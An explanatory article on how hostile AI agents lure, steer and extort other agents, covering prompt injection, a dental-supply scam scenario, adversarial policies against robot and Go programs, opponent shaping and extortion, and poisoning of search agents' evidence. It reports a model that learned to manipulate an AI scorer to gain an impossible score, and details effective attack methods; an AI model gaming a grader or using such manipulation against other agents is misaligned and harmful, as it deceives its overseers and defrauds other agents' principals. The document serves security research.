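# How hostile AI agents lure and manipulate other AI agents

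## What separates luring an agent from exploiting a flaw in it

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It may search the web, read documents, write messages, run code or spend money. As companies use more agents, those agents increasingly deal with other agents, some of which act for people who mean harm. A hostile agent can set out bait, talk to its target, watch how the target responds and change its approach. Computer security specialists have decades of experience with faulty software, but less with software that can be persuaded to do things.

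The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working description that covers any system that works towards a goal for a user with the help of external tools. The user, who may be a person or an organisation, is the agent's principal. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment form. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The model reads the task and the record so far and picks an action, then the harness executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

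*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect each other through messages or by changing a shared environment. By this definition, two agents that edit the same document form a multi-agent system even if they never send each other a message.

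When a tool returns a web page or an email, the text arrives in the same stream as the principal's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell which sentences to obey and which only to read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. The user types the hostile text in direct injection, while in indirect injection the agent fetches it as part of outside material. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions that lead the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack works only if the agent reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send things out.

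OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies prompt injection as social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing things they shouldn't. In December 2025, the company wrote that the problem, like web scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

### A buyer and two suppliers

Suppose a dental practice has an agent that buys its supplies, and the agent needs two hundred boxes of gloves by Friday.

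The first supplier it finds has left an administrator's password in a public file on its website. Anyone who finds the file can log in and change the bank account on the invoices, which would send the practice's money to a thief. This is a passive vulnerability, because the weakness existed before the buying agent arrived and would exist even if nobody exploited it. The supplier can remove it in a minute by changing the password.

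The second supplier uses a sales agent rather than a leaked password. The agent's operator wants to collect deposits for gloves that do not exist. The sales agent lists them at well below the going price. When the buying agent asks whether they are in stock, it sends a plausible inventory number. When the buying agent replies that its rules forbid payment before delivery, the sales agent says that a refundable deposit isn't a payment. When the buying agent objects that the account is in another company's name, the sales agent says for the first time that the gloves are in a partner's warehouse. It bases each answer on the last objection. This is adversarial interaction, in which an agent chooses its messages or behaviour, and often adapts them turn by turn, to change what another agent does.

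The buying agent went to the second supplier as part of its own task. Nobody broke into the practice's network to reach it. The low price worked as bait because the agent was doing its job of comparing prices, and a worse agent that never compared them would have been safer. An operator can't simply cut such an agent off from strangers, because its job is to deal with them.

The seller also responded to what the buyer did, which a leaked password cannot do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that attackers can refine an injection by watching how a system reacts and learning which wordings get past its safeguards. They also describe a "rug pull", in which an agent connects to a tool server it has reason to trust and the attacker later alters or redefines the tools. Checking the tools at connection would reveal nothing wrong. Similarly, an agent that has resisted many fixed attacks may still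 give way to an attacker who can see its refusals and adjust.

When an agent is lured, every component may have worked as designed. The marketplace displayed a listing, the messages arrived, and the bank moved money on a valid instruction. Even the model did roughly what its developers trained it to do, which is to take account of what the other party tells it.

An agent that pays deposits on nonexistent gloves already had a flaw before the attack, which is credulity. The distinction between passive and active therefore separates kinds of attack, not kinds of victim. Developers can't simply remove credulity, because a buying agent that disregarded everything suppliers told it couldn't buy anything. They need rules for which sources the agent should trust on which matters, and how much it may do based on what those sources say.

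Luring an agent is harder to distinguish from exploiting a flaw in it when the hostile text is static. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests this situation on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because they have many places where users can write, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. An agent doing an ordinary task reads the planted text along with everything else. Its own goal brought it to the page, and the site is working as designed, since a shop with customer reviews has to let customers write them. There is no back-and-forth between attacker and agent, but even that may be a matter of timing, because an attacker who checks which reviews worked and rewrites the others overnight is holding a slow conversation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most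 effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering and less like simple commands to override instructions. It seems best to treat the distinction as one of degree, based on how much an attacker learns from the victim and how quickly the attacker can use it.

Some attacks both exploit a flaw and lure the agent. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) studies attackers who first compromise the output of an agent's tools, a familiar kind of break-in, and then use that output to give the agent a false picture of its environment. Some of the traps contain false information. Others are structural and send the agent in circles whether or not it accepts anything untrue. In more than 11,000 runs with five leading agents, most of the agents entered the circular traps nearly every time and used up half their allotted steps before they got out or ran out of time. Agents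 that resisted false content still fell into the loops at high rates. An attacker can therefore trap an agent without deceiving it, and a defence that only checks facts would miss this.

### Honeypots, old and new

Computer security has long used bait, mostly for defence. A honeypot is made to look valuable so that a chosen kind of visitor will approach and engage with it. A 1976 United States federal standard defined "entrapment" as planting apparent flaws in a system to detect intruders or confuse them about which flaws to exploit. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an unauthorised user. His 1989 book about the case contains some of the earliest descriptions of honeypot techniques. In January 1991 Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories noticed a hacker trying to obtain a password file, and he and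 his colleagues built a closed-off environment where they could watch the man for several months. By 1999 Lance Spitzner was writing about how to build honeypots, and networks of them followed.

Some honeypots wait for visitors, while others visit suspicious websites posing as an ordinary victim. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to improve both kinds, because an agent can tailor the bait to each visitor and maintain the deception as the visitor explores. They offer no experiment to support this forecast, but the same reasoning would also apply to bait set by an attacker.

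With AI agents, the word "honeypot" now covers more than one kind of trap. A lure is a honeypot that a hostile agent or its operator sets for cooperating agents, while a decoy is one that a defender sets for attackers. Decoys aimed specifically at AI attackers date from late 2024, when two research groups separately planted prompt injections in honeypots to make an intruding agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026).

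A lure can use the same techniques as a decoy, but it works because honest agents have good reason to visit it. Honest users have no reason to visit a classic honeypot, so anyone who does is suspect.

The remaining sense is the honeypot test, in which researchers give an agent an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, though it does not use the name. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents, including news excerpts and scientific papers, which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another language model would score the reviews, and never when told that humans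 would. It obtained a score of 1000 on a scale from 0 to 10. When asked to make the score as low as possible, it adapted the trick and got −1000, although the documents contained no example of that.

The 4% figure doesn't show how current models behave, because the model was small even for its time and the experimenters had supplied the method. The comparison between the two audiences is more interesting, because the model used the trick only on the audience it could work on, though nobody had instructed it to attack anything. Hostility towards another agent can therefore come from training as well as from an operator's orders. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat the source of intent as a separate question about any attacker, and add a mixed case in which a human sets the broad aim and the agent works out the rest. The source of intent determines where to intervene, since controls on who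 may use a system do little about a habit the model has learned.

### Why securing agents one by one falls short

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and name seven factors that can cause them. One is multi-agent security, which they define as the protection of networks of differing agents and the systems those agents touch, with an emphasis on weaknesses that appear only when many agents interact. They argue that large numbers of agents make new methods of attack possible, and that the agents themselves are new targets. They call agents "vulnerable extensions of their principals", which describes the dental practice's position, since anyone who manipulates its buying agent can extract the practice's information or spend its money.

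Schroeder de Witt, who also contributed to that report, set out with 23 co-authors to make the subject its own field. Their list, in a version revised in 2026, is longer than the earlier one but roughly matches it.

| Hammond and colleagues | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm attacks | Swarm attacks | Many agents pool their resources to overwhelm or probe a target |
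| Heterogeneous attacks | Heterogeneous attacks | Agents with different abilities share out a task that safeguards would stop any one of them from completing |
| Social engineering at scale | Sociotechnical threats | Agents manipulate large numbers of people |
| Vulnerable AI agents | Privacy and information integrity; oversight attacks | Attackers extract secrets through an agent, redirect it, or subvert an agent that supervises others |
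| Cascading security failures | Cascade attacks | A local compromise spreads through the network |
| Undetectable threats | Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages or attacks in behaviour that looks normal |
| (under conflict, elsewhere in the report) | Conflict and social dilemmas | Mixed incentives lead to escalation or the ruin of a shared resource |
| – | Exploitation | Agents free-ride, or use an advantage in data or computing power to coerce others |
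| – | Physical and embodied attacks | One compromised robot corrupts what a whole fleet perceives |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add four difficulties that apply to all ten of these categories. Hostile behaviour can be too stealthy to observe, and it can emerge from interaction with no outside attacker. Security measures reduce usefulness, and one measure can undermine another.

Both groups conclude that making each agent secure does not make the group secure. The best quantitative evidence is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which both reports cite. The researchers split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. This establishes the principle, although the experiment involved a person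 misusing two models, not one agent luring another.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Suppose the dental practice adds a second agent that approves payments. The buying agent passes its tests because it can only file requests, and the approving agent passes because it pays only on well-formed requests from the buying agent. Neither test includes a seller who replies. The glove seller then persuades the buying agent to file a well-formed request for a refundable deposit. The approving agent never saw that conversation, so it has no reason to reject the request.

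This is harder when the agents have different owners. A company can apply one set of rules to all its own agents, but the seller belongs to someone else. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved* (2025) examines dealings across organisational boundaries, where an agent that was harmless on its own can become a threat, intentionally or not, once it takes input from an untrusted peer.

Work on individual agents is still useful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent could expose private data in one with broad access to files and passwords. Hammond and colleagues also want to build on the protection of single agents, and they acknowledge that a well-designed group might be more robust than any of its members. But in early 2025 they wrote that they knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems, and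 they proposed a programme of tests to fill the gap.

The lists of threats also don't show how often any of them occurs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they set out to describe attacks that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible, many of which have not yet been widely observed. They also point out that an agent that protected itself by suspecting every teammate of secret malice would stop cooperating, and the group would lose the benefits of working together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* page invites research proposals on several questions, including how well cooperation survives a small number of malicious agents.

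## How an opponent's behaviour alone can steer a learning agent

An attacker can steer an agent through its behaviour alone, without sending messages, planting text for the agent to read or tampering with its software. In games and simulations where a player can only move, researchers have trained players whose moves make a competent opponent fall over, lose from a winning position or accept a bad deal. Some of these attacks exploit the victim's existing habits, while others change what it learns.

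### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studies simulated robots that compete in pairs. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot has a policy, here a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next movement. Other researchers had already trained these policies for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents.

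The attacker controls the blocker's body and nothing else. It can sample the runner's actions but can't inspect the runner's network, and it can change what the runner sees only by moving. The runner's policy stays fixed, as it would in a product that a company has tested and shipped. A fixed opponent is, for the attacker's purposes, part of the scenery. The two-player game therefore becomes an ordinary problem of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The attacker searches for a policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises

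$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)},a_\alpha^{(t)},s^{(t+1)}\big),\qquad a_\alpha^{(t)}\sim\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s^{(t)})$$

Here $s^{(t)}$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$, $a_\alpha^{(t)}$ is the attacker's action, $R_\alpha$ is its reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The victim's behaviour enters the formula only through how one state leads to the next. The attacker receives its reward at the end of each bout. The reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, and it includes nothing extra for confusing the runner.

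After training for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, the attacker had learned to collapse in a contorted heap. It never stood up, but it won 86% of bouts, compared with 47% for a normally trained blocker.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game, so a strange opponent was not enough to make the runner lose. To test whether the attacker won by physically getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by fixing its view of the blocker at a typical starting position. The blindfolded runner did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time, so its earlier losses came from seeing the attacker's body.

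The method's success varied by game and by victim. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. Four-legged robots were even harder to beat. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the attacker controls, and the victim observes, fewer joint positions. That is plausible, but four-legged robots are also harder to knock over than two-legged ones.

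Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. It won by lying where the runner would trip over it. The researchers took this cruder method as a sign that retraining had removed some of the runner's confusion.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

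In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a player far more skilled than the clumsy simulated robots was also vulnerable. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training, however, it had more access than the robot attacker because it could run KataGo's network on any board position, as anyone who downloads the program can. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies while searching ahead.

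The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing each move without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too, which ended the game. These wins could look like a quirk of the rules, so Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack.

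The second attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, and KataGo let it capture the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched program searching ten million positions per move. Yet even amateurs beat these attackers. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

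KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written ring positions, a share they later raised to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also tried their own defence, with nine rounds of training an attacker to beat the program and then training the program to beat that attacker.

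| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the 2023 attacks too | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
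| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board prevents it from capturing one in return. The other attacks in the table all use rings. A human would find the variations slight and no harder to counter than the original, but a program trained to handle one ring didn't reliably handle the next.

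Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, so they built a professional-level Go program on a different design, the vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that program too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

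The defences reduced win rates at high search to well below the original 97%, and the separately trained attacker became somewhat less effective when KataGo searched longer. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. An attacker needs many practice games against its target, which the operator of a private agent could try to prevent. However, the original attack also worked on programs it had not trained against, which suggests that practising on a similar agent may sometimes be enough.

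### Opponent shaping

An opponent can also attack a victim that is still learning by influencing what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate another player's learning and so its later behaviour.

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get a good payoff if both cooperate and a poor one if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets the best payoff and the other gets the worst. In any single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two programs that each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment usually learn to defect in every round.

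In 2017, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner, known as LOLA, that takes the other player's learning into account. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the long-run scores they can expect. A naive learner changes its policy in whatever direction most increases its own score, so player 2 takes the step $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. LOLA chooses $\theta^1$ to do well after that step:

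$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\;\approx\;V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

With its own step size $\delta$, player 1 then makes the update

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first added term is the naive learner's rule. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much player 1 would gain from each change in player 2, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how player 1's behaviour changes the direction of player 2's learning. Their product moves player 1 towards behaviour that teaches player 2 to act in ways that benefit player 1.

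Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 0, and the other got −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When LOLA met a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than the two naive learners playing each other, so shaping an opponent's learning isn't hostile in itself.

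LOLA is awkward to use as an attack. It needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them, looks only one learning step ahead, and assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this last assumption as "arrogant", because LOLA agents expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the derivatives. Their method, M-FOS, treats a whole game of many rounds as a single move in a larger game, which they call the meta-game:

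- **State:** the policies that both players used in the last game.
- **Action:** the policy that the shaper will use in the next game.
- **Reward:** the shaper's total score in that next game.

Between games, the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, which the shaper doesn't need to know. Standard reinforcement learning trains the shaper to maximise its total reward over a hundred games. The shaper can therefore lose points early if that changes the opponent's policy in a way that earns the shaper more later.

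With the same payoffs that LOLA faced, the shaper averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The victim would have done better by defecting in every round, since that never yields less than −2. The shaper played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then switched back and forth between demanding an unfair share and simply defecting. Each learning step took the victim only part of the way to its best reply, and the shaper changed strategy before the victim reached it. LOLA did little better as a victim, averaging −2.09 to the shaper's −0.73.

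In these small games, the shaper could read its opponent's policy directly, which a real attacker usually couldn't. In the Coin Game, it saw only its opponent's behaviour. Two players, each assigned a colour, collect coloured coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. The shaper scored 44.26 against −24.62 for a standard learner. The learner came to pick up more of its own coins, but its negative score means that the shaper was taking them as well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as guiding a naive partner towards socially optimal cooperation.

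### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A shaper can also profit from a victim that makes no mistakes, as William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The shaper, called an extortioner, looks only at the last round and cooperates in the next with the probabilities below, which follow from a general formula in *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023).

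| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Victim's payoff | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

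The fifth column counts the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and subtracts that from the probability in the fourth. In every row, the last column is 26 times the fifth. Over a long game the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the fifth column must average zero. The last column must then average zero too. If $s_E$ and $s_V$ are the average scores of extortioner and victim,

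$$s_E-1=3\,(s_V-1)$$

The extortioner's surplus over 1 is three times the victim's, and nothing in the argument depends on how the victim plays.

If the victim always cooperates, only the outcomes in the first and third rows occur. Their changes cancel when both players cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, per round, and the victim averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If the victim always defects, both end up with 1 per round.

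No other strategy gives the victim more than 1.91. Three times the extortioner's payoff plus twice the victim's is 15 in any round where the victim cooperates, and 10 or 5 where it defects. The average of this sum, $3s_E+2s_V$, therefore can't exceed 15, and combining this with the fixed relation between the scores gives $s_V\le 21/11$. Only constant cooperation reaches that limit. A victim that improves its own score step by step will therefore tend to move towards full cooperation, and the extortioner will gain three points for every point the victim gains.

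An agent can learn to extort its opponent without being programmed to. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS, an opponent-shaping method, against an opponent that always plays its best reply, M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion.

Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner can change its strategy. Against a fixed extortioner, a victim that plays tit-for-tat leaves both players with a payoff of 1 per round. That is 0.91 less than the victim would earn by giving in, and it gets nothing in return. Press and Dyson concluded that only a player with a theory of mind, a grasp of how its opponent thinks, can do better than give in. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

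Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable, which they call "unbending". One type keeps the victim's shortfall from 3 at a set multiple of the extortioner's. If the multiple is two, an extortioner demanding a factor of 3 gets 2.2 per round and the victim gets 1.4. Lowering the factor to 2 raises the extortioner's score to 2.33, and as the factor approaches 1, both scores approach 3. An extortioner that learns from its results will therefore lower its demands. Compared with giving in, the victim loses about 0.51 per round while it holds out and gains about 1.09 per round once the split is fair, so it gains overall if the fair period lasts at least half as long as the resistance.

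People often resist extortion in experiments, giving up some of their own payoff to do so. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate computer players did better than generous ones in long games where the human players knew they faced a computer. That fits the theory, since there is little point in punishing an opponent that won't learn from it. Programs can also resist. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that sophisticated strategies in a tournament of 204 recognised extortion and adapted to it.

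### Language models and agents with fixed weights

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* as the first study of shaping between language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D". The victim updated its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five games.

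Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring 1.00 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and its victim 0.10. By then the shaper was defecting almost all the time, while the victim went on cooperating. In a control experiment, extra information about past rounds didn't produce this effect without the shaping procedure. The same method helped both sides in the stag hunt, a game where two players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice. It raised both scores from 1.30 to about 3.96.

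Many deployed agents, however, keep their weights fixed while they work. LOLA's extra term then has no learning step to influence. M-FOS and the method used by Garcia Segura and colleagues also lack the changes between games that they rely on. But a language model can still adapt to what it has read so far in an encounter, which researchers call in-context learning.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent's behaviour alone is enough to extort a learning agent. They trained a small neural network to play the prisoner's dilemma against randomly drawn opponents, without telling it which one it faced. It learned to infer each opponent's strategy from the moves and settle on the best reply within a 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it.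 The frozen player gave in because it was good at adapting to its opponent. When two such extortioners trained against each other, the pressure each put on the other led both to cooperate, so the outcome depends on whether the other side can exert pressure too.

A fixed agent is fully exposed to adversarial policies, since the runner and KataGo were both frozen when they lost. Freezing even helps the attacker, who can practise against an opponent that doesn't change. Extortion should also work on a fixed agent to the extent that the agent adapts within an encounter, but it requires repeated dealings in which the extortioner can reward and punish. A supplier that sells to the dental practice's buying agent only once can't do this. A supplier that the agent orders from every week could deliver late after each refused price rise and on time after each accepted one, until agreeing looked like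 the best policy.

If the harness clears the record after each order, the supplier has to start influencing the buying agent all over again. The supplier's influence can last if the harness saves notes between orders, or if a developer later trains the model on logs of its past dealings. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that if an agent trains on data from its interactions, an opponent could influence its weights even without access to the agent.

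The evidence that a language model with fixed weights can be extorted is indirect. Weis and colleagues used small networks built for one game, while the language model in the 2025 study changed its weights between games. The players could not talk in either experiment, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether conversation would strengthen or weaken shaping.

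## Bait placed where agents search, browse and choose tools

An attacker who plants a web page only needs it to be in place when an agent goes looking for something. The attacker doesn't have to interact with the agent repeatedly or know how it learns. Agents that search the web, fill in forms or pick tools look for things all the time, and often no person reads the pages they find.

### The stages of a lure

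Suppose the glove seller puts up a shop page and waits. Before the page can cost anyone money, a buying agent has to find it, choose it over other shops, open it, stay long enough to reach the request for a deposit, and pay.

| Stage | What the attacker controls | What could stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the lure | Where the page or tool appears, which search terms it matches, how many related pages exist | A search engine that demotes it, or a list of approved sites |
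| The agent selects it | Title, summary, price, ratings, tool description | Comparison with independent sources |
| The agent enters | The content of the page, which may differ for agents and for people | A check that both receive the same page |
| The agent stays | Links, forms, extra steps, replies to questions | A limit on steps, time or spending |
| The agent acts | The wording of the request and what the action sets off | Permissions tied to the task, or a person's approval |

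The later stages can stretch over many pages. *WebTrap* (2026), a study of hijacking browser agents mid-task, places three traps along a route through a website. The first, on the starting page, draws the agent onto the route. The second, about two-thirds of the way along, keeps it moving, and the third, at the end, directs it into the area where the attacker wants it to act. A seller that answers the agent's questions can also keep it there through conversation.

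The stages multiply. If 10,000 agents are shopping for gloves, 2% of them see the lure, 30% of those open it and 10% of those pay the deposit, the number that pay is

$$10{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.30\times 0.10=6$$

Suppose 200 agents see the title of a seller's page, 30% open the page, and 10% of those pay, so 6 agents pay in total. A better title that raises the opening rate to 90% would increase the total to 18, even though the request for money is no more convincing. This assumes that the 120 extra visitors are as easy to fool as the original 60. If only 5% of the extra visitors paid, the total would be 12. The seller can check this with an ordinary website log, which records how many visitors opened the page and how many went on to pay.

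Many experiments show the agent the bait directly, so their success rates apply to the 200 agents in this example that see it, not to all 10,000.

### Planted evidence in search results

In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection report invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a health bracelet. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one example of how people manipulate web content to influence what AI systems retrieve and recommend.

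Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested which kinds of planted evidence work. They gave 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology to 13 models running as search agents. They replaced either the top search result or the top three with their own material and left the rest unchanged. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The overall success rate ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

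| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Success against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False facts hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently unrelated sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
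| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Against Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages appeared to come from separate sources. Extra copies of a single source made almost no difference. Placing the pages at the top or bottom of the search results had no significant effect.

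The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern over a whole search. Agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the effect of a single planted page, but attacks succeed significantly more often if the attacker can place one coordinated entry in the results of every query. Cross-checking protects an agent only if the other sources are independent, and an attacker can publish several websites for little more than the cost of one.

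Of the failed attacks that used a fake authority and a chain of citations, 15% still moved the answer towards the attacker's aim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the answer to the same question on clean results.

Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, whereas Bi and colleagues tracked whether each of ten agents saw a fake brand, treated it as a candidate, opened an independent page to check it, and recommended it. They mixed 770 planted pages into 72,039 real ones and presented the same false claim in three forms: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports.

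After seeing a fake brand, the ten agents recommended it about 43% of the time when the claim was a bare assertion and 51% when it had apparent support. A prompt warning them about poisoned evidence lowered these figures to 29% and 39%. The warning also led agents to obtain independent evidence in more runs, up from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three forms of the claim, so less checking doesn't explain why the better-supported claims succeeded more often.

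Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads agents to recover after accepting a fake brand. Their figures suggest that agents have more trouble finding independent evidence than acting on it. Few agents that had accepted a fake brand found such evidence, but among the warned agents that did, 17 of 23 dropped the brand.

Turning on explicit reasoning also cut recommendations of fake brands, by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models that the researchers tested this way. The warning increased token use by about a quarter on average and made the answers of all ten agents slightly less useful.

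Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score in the first study, but without a warning, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brands in 30 to 52% of the cases where it saw them. The two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because Bi and colleagues counted even weak recommendations such as "worth considering".

### Choosing a tool

A malicious tool can do harm as soon as an agent installs it, whereas a bad product recommendation does harm only if someone buys the product. Agents often find tools through short descriptions written by the tools' developers. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* cites a 2025 attack by Mo and colleagues that uses attractive descriptions to get agents to call malicious tools.

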